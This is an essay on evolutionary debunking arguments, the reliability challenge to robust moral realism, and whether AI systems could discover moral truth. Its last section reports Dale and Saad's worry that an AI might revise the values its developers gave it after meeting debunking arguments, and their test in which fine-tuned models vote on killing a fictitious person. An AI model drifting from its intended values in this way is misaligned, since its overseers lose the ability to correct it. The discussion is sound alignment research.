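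They could also count the hypnotist's random choice as part of Connie's method, which would make her belief unsafe. But suppose instead that the hypnotist was always going to choose that sentence because "methane" sounds pleasant. Then Connie could not easily have ended up with a false belief, even if the hypnotism is part of her method. She still seems to lose her reason for the belief when she finds out about the hypnotism. Her position now closely resembles ours, if evolution was bound to give us our moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth.

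In *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, Schechter has a "strong suspicion" that showing our beliefs to be safe and sensitive has little to do with explaining their reliability. Clarke-Doane and Baras list him among those who think that a belief can lose its justification even when neither the belief nor the truth could have been different. If he is right, Modal Security is too permissive, since it would protect our belief in any necessary truth that we were bound to believe, however we came to believe it. Schechter admits that he has no general theory of explanation to offer instead.

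### Korman and Locke's dilemma

In *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke (2023) argue that the versions of the principle proposed so far are either too weak to protect moral beliefs or too strong to be true.

They accept a weak version, on which evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves us unjustified in thinking that the belief is safe and sensitive. We think our belief that we should keep promises is safe partly because we think promises would create obligations in any similar situation, which is itself a moral belief. If learning that moral facts don't explain our moral beliefs undermines those beliefs, it also undermines our grounds for thinking them safe. As Korman and Locke put it, "defeat trickles up". A critic of realism can therefore accept the weak version.

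A stronger version would require evidence that the belief is *not* safe or *not* sensitive. Critics of realism have no such evidence, but this requirement is too strict. Suppose Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she believes Abe because Ben vouches for him. Cas, whom she has excellent reason to trust, then tells her that Ben is untrustworthy. Wanda should give up her belief about worms, although she has no evidence that Abe is unreliable.

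Clarke-Doane and Baras had already revised their principle to deal with a case like this. In the revised version, undermining evidence must either give us direct reason to doubt that a belief is safe or sensitive, or undermine our belief that it is both. Korman and Locke reply that this version is again too weak. If the lack of an explanation undermines our moral beliefs, it also undermines our belief that they are safe, which satisfies the second condition.

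Korman and Locke have not shown here that the lack of an explanation undermines moral beliefs. Defeat can trickle up only if those beliefs are defeated first, and Clarke-Doane denies that they are. But Korman and Locke show that he cannot settle the matter by appealing to the revised principle. The word "by" in the 2016 version would have blocked their argument, though they think that version has counterexamples.

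### What is possible for all we know

Topey (2020), in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility*, argues that metaphysical necessity is irrelevant to whether we are right by luck. In an example Topey takes from Collin, someone trying to find out who their biological parents are may have several candidates to consider, even though many philosophers think that nobody could have had different parents. Suppose this person would have settled on the same couple whoever the parents turned out to be. It would be no comfort to learn that, if the couple are the parents, nobody else could have been.

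Topey therefore proposes that we judge safety and sensitivity by looking at situations that might, for all we know, be our own. We are not absolutely certain of any basic moral truth, so for each one, these situations include some in which it is false. If robust realism is right, the natural world could be the same in such a situation, and we would then have the same moral beliefs. So on this test, our moral beliefs are no longer automatically sensitive.

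This proposal fits Field's question better than Clarke-Doane's reading does, because we are worried about whether we have got morality wrong in the actual world. But Topey accepts that simple sensitivity is too demanding. A juror with abundant evidence can reasonably believe that nobody framed the defendant in an elaborate plot, although the juror would believe this even if somebody had. Topey thinks that a modified condition can deal with such cases. It would also have to avoid undermining our belief that atoms arranged in the shape of a car make up a car, or it would threaten far more than morality.

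### Mathematics and pluralism

Clarke-Doane's book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) compares the two subjects at length. His *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) summarizes the book's conclusion that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral beliefs to be self-evident, provable or supported by observation. Anyone who rejects moral realism because of worries about knowledge should therefore reject mathematical realism too. This is awkward for philosophers who believe in the mathematics that science uses but not in moral facts.

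Paul Horwich objects that mathematics is supported by its role in explaining the physical world, a role morality doesn't have. In his 2024 *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane answers that this objection requires a useful distinction between mathematical and physical things, which he cannot find in modern physics. The Standard Model of particle physics, for example, describes charged particles as curving abstract "internal spaces". He doesn't see how calling these spaces physical would make it easier to explain our reliability about them.

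Clarke-Doane does find a difference between the subjects, but it concerns pluralism. Euclid's Parallel Postulate implies that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one parallel to that line. The postulate is true in Euclidean geometry and false in some others. Unless we are asking about physical space, there is no further question of which geometry is correct. Clarke-Doane thinks we can treat the Axiom of Choice the same way. According to this axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. A pluralist says that the axiom is true of some set-like objects and false of others, and that both kinds exist.

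Pluralism makes it easy to explain how mathematicians are reliable. If they had adopted different axioms, they would have had true beliefs about different objects, provided the axioms made sense. In 2016 Clarke-Doane suggested that mathematical beliefs may be safe even without pluralism, because evolution may have made the core ones inevitable. In the *Replies* he says that if we could easily have had different mathematical beliefs, we could easily have had false ones, and that a mathematical realist should therefore be a pluralist.

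Clarke-Doane does not extend his pluralism to arithmetic. The physicist Sean Carroll wants to treat mathematics with no physical application as claims about what follows from chosen axioms. Clarke-Doane objects that we would then have to treat claims about whether axioms are consistent the same way, including claims about the axioms of the physics Carroll favours. He thinks there must be a fact about whether a computer searching for a contradiction would ever find one, and such facts belong to arithmetic. Pluralism therefore cannot explain our reliability about arithmetic, and Clarke-Doane would still need something like the evolutionary answer to explain it.

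### Why moral facts leave open what to do

Suppose that moral reality is just as plentiful. Then it may be true both that we ought to kill one person to save five and that we ought* not to, where ought* is a rival property to ought. In geometry we could stop there, since each claim is true of its own subject. But we would still have to either kill the one or not, and knowing both facts does not settle which to do. Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument, after G. E. Moore's argument that we can know every descriptive fact about something and still wonder whether it is good.

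He concludes that practical questions, questions about what to do, are objective in a way that mathematical questions are not, because they demand a single answer. Facts cannot make them objective, since we can know all the facts, including facts about what we ought to do, and still have to decide. That decision is an act and does not have to match any fact. In his view, practical questions demand one answer because we can do only one thing.

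Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, doubts that the question stays open. Perhaps anyone who understands the word "ought" and accepts that they ought to do something must also intend to do it, barring conflict or weakness of will. Learning about an alien moral practice might make us reconsider whether we ought to kill the one, but we would not be certain that we ought to and still wonder whether to do it.

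In the *Replies*, Clarke-Doane answers a similar suggestion by saying that in ordinary speech we use "ought to be done" to answer the question of what to do, not to describe an act. He thereby accepts much of what Berry says about "ought", but this doesn't help the robust realist, who holds that "ought" does describe something.

Sarah McGrath objects that there might be no rival properties like ought*. Clarke-Doane replies that we could still ask whether to be guided by moral properties at all. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. McGrath suggests that moral theories might explain why certain things are the things to do, without settling what to do. Clarke-Doane thinks this would make ethics no more practical than sociology.

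Berry's second objection concerns practical questions. Clarke-Doane allows that pluralism could explain our reliability about any moral facts there are, but denies that it could remove the parallel worry about practical questions, because we have to take a stand on them. Berry asks why taking a stand should commit us to thinking that our choice specially fits anything. If it doesn't commit us to that, there is no coincidence to explain. This seems right, and Clarke-Doane's own claim that practical questions are not settled by facts supports it.

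Robust realists cannot give this response, because they think that the correctness of moral judgments depends on facts. The New Open Question Argument also threatens Enoch's argument from deliberation. If we would still have to decide what to do after learning the truth about what we should do, it is no longer clear why deliberation needs such truths.

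## Whether an AI could discover moral truth

If robust realism is true, moral facts cannot affect an AI or us, so if an AI's moral beliefs were mostly true, something else would have to explain why. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but the same problem arises for the moral claims they produce. An AI could do better than people by starting from truer moral beliefs, or by reasoning better from the same ones.

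### Where a model's moral judgments come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. People then compare the model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict which answers these raters prefer. They adjust the first model to give more answers of that kind. Some developers let AI systems do part of the rating, but those systems also learned from human writing. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) therefore regards the ethics of current systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, and sometimes of their users'.

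The prediction stage alone teaches a model a lot about what people think is wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) took four models straight from this stage and, without giving them any human labels, used an algorithm to search for the set of moral verdicts that fit together best. These verdicts scored higher than those of ordinary chatbots on two standard tests. But people supplied the correct answers to those tests, so a high score shows only that a model has absorbed common human judgments. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), training mainly on English text can also tilt models towards the values of rich Western societies.

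We can explain why a model's moral judgments resemble ours, but moral facts play no part in the explanation. When a rater prefers an answer that condemns cruelty, the preference is explained by the rater's upbringing and instructions and not, on the robust realist's view, by the wrongness of cruelty. So the model starts with whatever reliability its human sources have. Sparks warns in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that machines trained to predict our moral judgments would copy the judgments of imperfect people at one particular time.

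Lu uses the phrase "AI's own ethics" only for a system that could work out its own principles, intend to follow them and revise them on reflection. Such a system might come to disagree with its designers on many points. But if robust realism is true, the moral facts would not have influenced its reflection either.

### Do the realists' answers extend to AI?

Enoch's third-factor explanation begins with natural selection, which shaped people but not language models. It can be extended to a model by a fairly direct inference. If survival is good, selection gave people many true moral beliefs, and the model learned those beliefs from people. This explains the model's reliability only where it agrees with us. If the model rejected something nearly everyone believes, Enoch's explanation would give us no reason to think it had moved closer to the truth, unless it had reasoned well from true beliefs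 it shares with us.

Selection may come to shape AI systems too, as Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The systems that spread might then be those that value whatever helps them spread, and they could use Enoch's explanation to defend that value, just as Street's insect-like people could defend theirs.

Clarke-Doane's defence seems harder to extend to an AI. He suggests that our core moral beliefs may be safe because evolution made them hard to avoid. But developers can give a model different values by changing the instructions to the raters. So even if its moral beliefs are necessarily true, it could easily have had false ones. If that is right, we have a reason to doubt that its beliefs are safe, and Modal Security no longer blocks the reliability challenge. This too is an inference, because Clarke-Doane's argument is about human beliefs.

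The inference is stronger for some beliefs than for others. Nearly all human writing condemns torturing people for fun, and no company wants to sell a model that recommends it, so a model could not easily have come to approve of it. Opinions about animals, punishment and property vary much more. One could also treat the finished model as the method and ignore how its developers chose its values. An answer then counts as safe if the model gives it every time and it is necessarily true. But Connie's belief about methane, which she held only because of a hypnotist, counted as safe in the same way.

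### Two models and a hundred pigs

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He doubts there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case. A robust realist will probably say there is.

Suppose developers train two equally able models. Model A gives a pig's pain the same weight as similar pain in a person, and model B gives it a hundredth of that weight. An experiment would cause severe pain to 100 pigs and spare 10 people equally severe pain. Model A counts 100 units of harm against 10 units of benefit and rejects the experiment. Model B counts 1 unit of harm against the same benefit and approves it.

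The two models agree about everything that pigs and people feel, and each can defend its verdict with a coherent view. Model A argues that species matters no more than race, and that people who eat pigs have an obvious motive for thinking otherwise. Model B argues that the strongest moral claims come from relationships and agreements in which pigs cannot take part. Asked about human babies, who can't make agreements either, Model B replies that they belong to families and will one day be able to, which it considers an important difference and Model A considers an excuse.

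Greater ability would correct some mistakes. Model A would approve the experiment if it turned out to need fewer than ten pigs, and model B would reject it if it turned out to need more than 1,000. A more able model would also be better at noticing that it had given a dog's pain more weight than a pig's for no reason it could defend. It might avoid the human habit of caring hardly more about a thousand victims than about ten, which conflicts with what most people say they believe. But these corrections wouldn't settle whether to multiply by 1 or by 1/100. We could call model B's low weight a bias only if we already thought it was too low.

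If the developers had chosen between the two weights by tossing a coin, the model would have had at most an even chance of getting the right one, however clever it was. Pluralists could say that each model is right about its own kind of wrongness, but we would still have to decide whether to run the experiment.

### The case for optimism

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research group Forethought, the blogger puts the odds at about 60% that people could, at least in principle, build AIs that find the correct answers to major moral questions. The blogger also thinks that even AIs that failed would probably get closer than people have.

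The essay gives three general reasons to think AIs could make progress in philosophy. First, philosophy needs few experiments, so progress could be quick. Second, humans know many things that nobody can check directly, even though evolution selected us for reproduction rather than philosophy, and developers could deliberately aim for philosophical ability. Third, a world with very advanced AI would have a huge amount of intellectual labour available for inventing better methods.

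The second reason bears most directly on the reliability challenge. One of the blogger's examples is our knowledge that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. We have never checked this, but our evidence about nearer stars supports the physical theory that predicts it, and that evidence depends on what stars are like. On robust realism, nothing we observe depends on the moral facts in this way. The comparison with humans also assumes that we have moral knowledge, which is what realists have trouble explaining.

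The 60% figure is a personal estimate that does not assume robust realism. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if moral truth depends on what we would value under ideal conditions, an AI could find it more easily, because it could investigate what we would value. Someone could accept the estimate for that reason and still think an AI is much less likely to discover the kind of moral facts Enoch believes in.

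In one of the specific plans the essay describes, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on our being able to recognise better philosophy than we can produce, as many people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to match him. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the process might lead to several different moral views, since the ideal Kantian may be no worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. If so, Models A and B could both keep earning high grades.

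Graders may also reward arguments for sounding good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model compared moral arguments and was trained on its own ratings of their quality. Its ratings resembled those of human annotators, but the training made models "decisive but pliable". *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that current training produces "moral ventriloquism", in which models pick up the style of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads to it in people. Some models made choices that did not match the sophisticated justifications they gave.

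Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may come from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, to reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. The developers would see which AI did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then ask that AI moral questions.

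Good reasoning in those subjects may not be enough in ethics. Models A and B could make identical forecasts and prove the same theorems, because how much a pig's pain matters makes no difference to either task. Shulman's test would then rank them equally. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that getting morality right may require the right starting intuitions, but replies that training a superintelligence might produce accurate ones because it would remove the usual human biases. This could help with errors we can identify as biases, but it doesn't explain why the remaining intuitions would be true.

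Carlsmith also points out that researchers can assess an AI's long-range forecasting by testing it on shorter-range forecasts and waiting for the results. In ethics, no such results arrive. Waiting can show us what people come to agree on, but not whether they are right. Some researchers have proposed debates between AI systems as a way of finding the truth, but these face the same difficulty. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers need a known correct answer to confirm that a debate has reached it.

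### The comparison with mathematics

Mathematics may be a better precedent, because numbers don't affect AI systems either, but proving theorems doesn't answer the reliability challenge. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It can show that a theorem follows from the axioms, but the challenge is about the axioms themselves. A checker will accept a correct proof whether it uses the Axiom of Choice or the axiom's denial.

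Similarly, a checker could certify both models' reasoning about the pigs. It would confirm that, if the right choice is the one with the better balance of benefits and harms, the experiment is wrong if a pig's pain counts fully and acceptable if it counts for a hundredth as much. People can work out both results without a superintelligence.

People often fail to see what their principles imply, and some moral disagreements may persist for this reason. An AI that worked out the consequences of moral principles as well as it proves theorems could settle those disagreements. It might also discover that a popular moral theory contradicts itself. Either result would be progress, and a robust realist who thinks our starting points are mostly true could expect it to bring us closer to the moral facts.

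### When would agreement be evidence?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training many different AIs and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more independent their errors are. Suppose we think a moral claim is as likely to be true as false, and we ask five AIs, each of which has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five accept the claim is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, if it is true, and 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, if it is false. So if all five accept it, we should be about 99% confident that it is true. But if all five took their answer from the same source, their agreement would count as only one opinion, and we should be only 70% confident.

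Today's models are much closer to the second case, because their developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing. If they all condemn cruelty, their agreement is mostly evidence about what people have written.

Independence would not be enough either. If each AI had only a 50% chance of being right, agreement among five independent AIs would leave our confidence at 50%. Their agreement would raise it only if each AI were more reliable than chance, and the reliability challenge for robust realists is to explain how anyone's moral beliefs could be that reliable.

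Agreement among AIs with very different designs and training would still be surprising, like Baras's two coins that land in the same sequence. We would look for a common cause. For example, the AIs might all come to approve of cooperation because it helps with almost any goal. If moral facts cause nothing, the truth of the AIs' beliefs could not be the cause. A realist could say that the AIs had all reasoned well from true premises, but would then have to explain how they all came to have true premises.

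*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, distinguishes whether people would come to agree after hearing all the arguments from whether they would then be right. The first question is psychological, and AI could help answer it. Realists and their opponents could accept the same answer to it and still disagree about the second.

### Debunking arguments and AI alignment

An AI that knew the moral truth might not act on it. Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence could have bad goals even if moral realism is true. Getting AI systems to act on appropriate values is known as the alignment problem. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine how evolutionary debunking arguments bear on this problem.

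Dale and Saad begin with a sweeping argument that natural selection has left our values deeply mistaken in ways we cannot correct. If this is right, we cannot make a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. They argue that telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not avoid the problem, because choosing this instruction is itself a value judgment and the argument applies to it too. They think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible kind, but that narrower ones could also matter. An argument that discredited our belief in the special importance of humans, for example, could leave us unsure how to weigh human interests against those of AIs.

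Debunking arguments, even unsound ones, could also change an AI's values after its developers had got them right. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep a capable AI from learning about such arguments. The premises are scattered throughout its training data, and an AI that noticed gaps in the data might infer that someone had hidden a good reason for it to change its values. Training it to respond to debunking arguments is also risky, because it might apply them to its own values. It would know that humans chose its original values, and that humans often influence others for reasons unrelated to the truth. If developers could easily have given it different values, it would have a stronger case for doubting its own than Street has for doubting ours.

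Dale and Saad conclude that developers should prefer AIs that change their values too little over AIs that change them too much. Almost any powerful AI could become dangerous by responding badly to a debunking argument, though responding correctly would not make a dangerous AI safe. They also want humans to be able to correct an AI's mistakes.

Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test this, they suggest fine-tuning three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in duties that do not depend only on consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution led us to believe early death is bad, for reasons unconnected with moral facts. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone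 in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

Dale and Saad accept that this would work badly where delay is dangerous, as in motorway driving. In other settings, a parliament could prevent a disaster even if no member knew the moral truth, as long as the same bad argument did not persuade every member. Three copies of one model might be so similar that one bad argument would persuade them all, even if they had different instructions.
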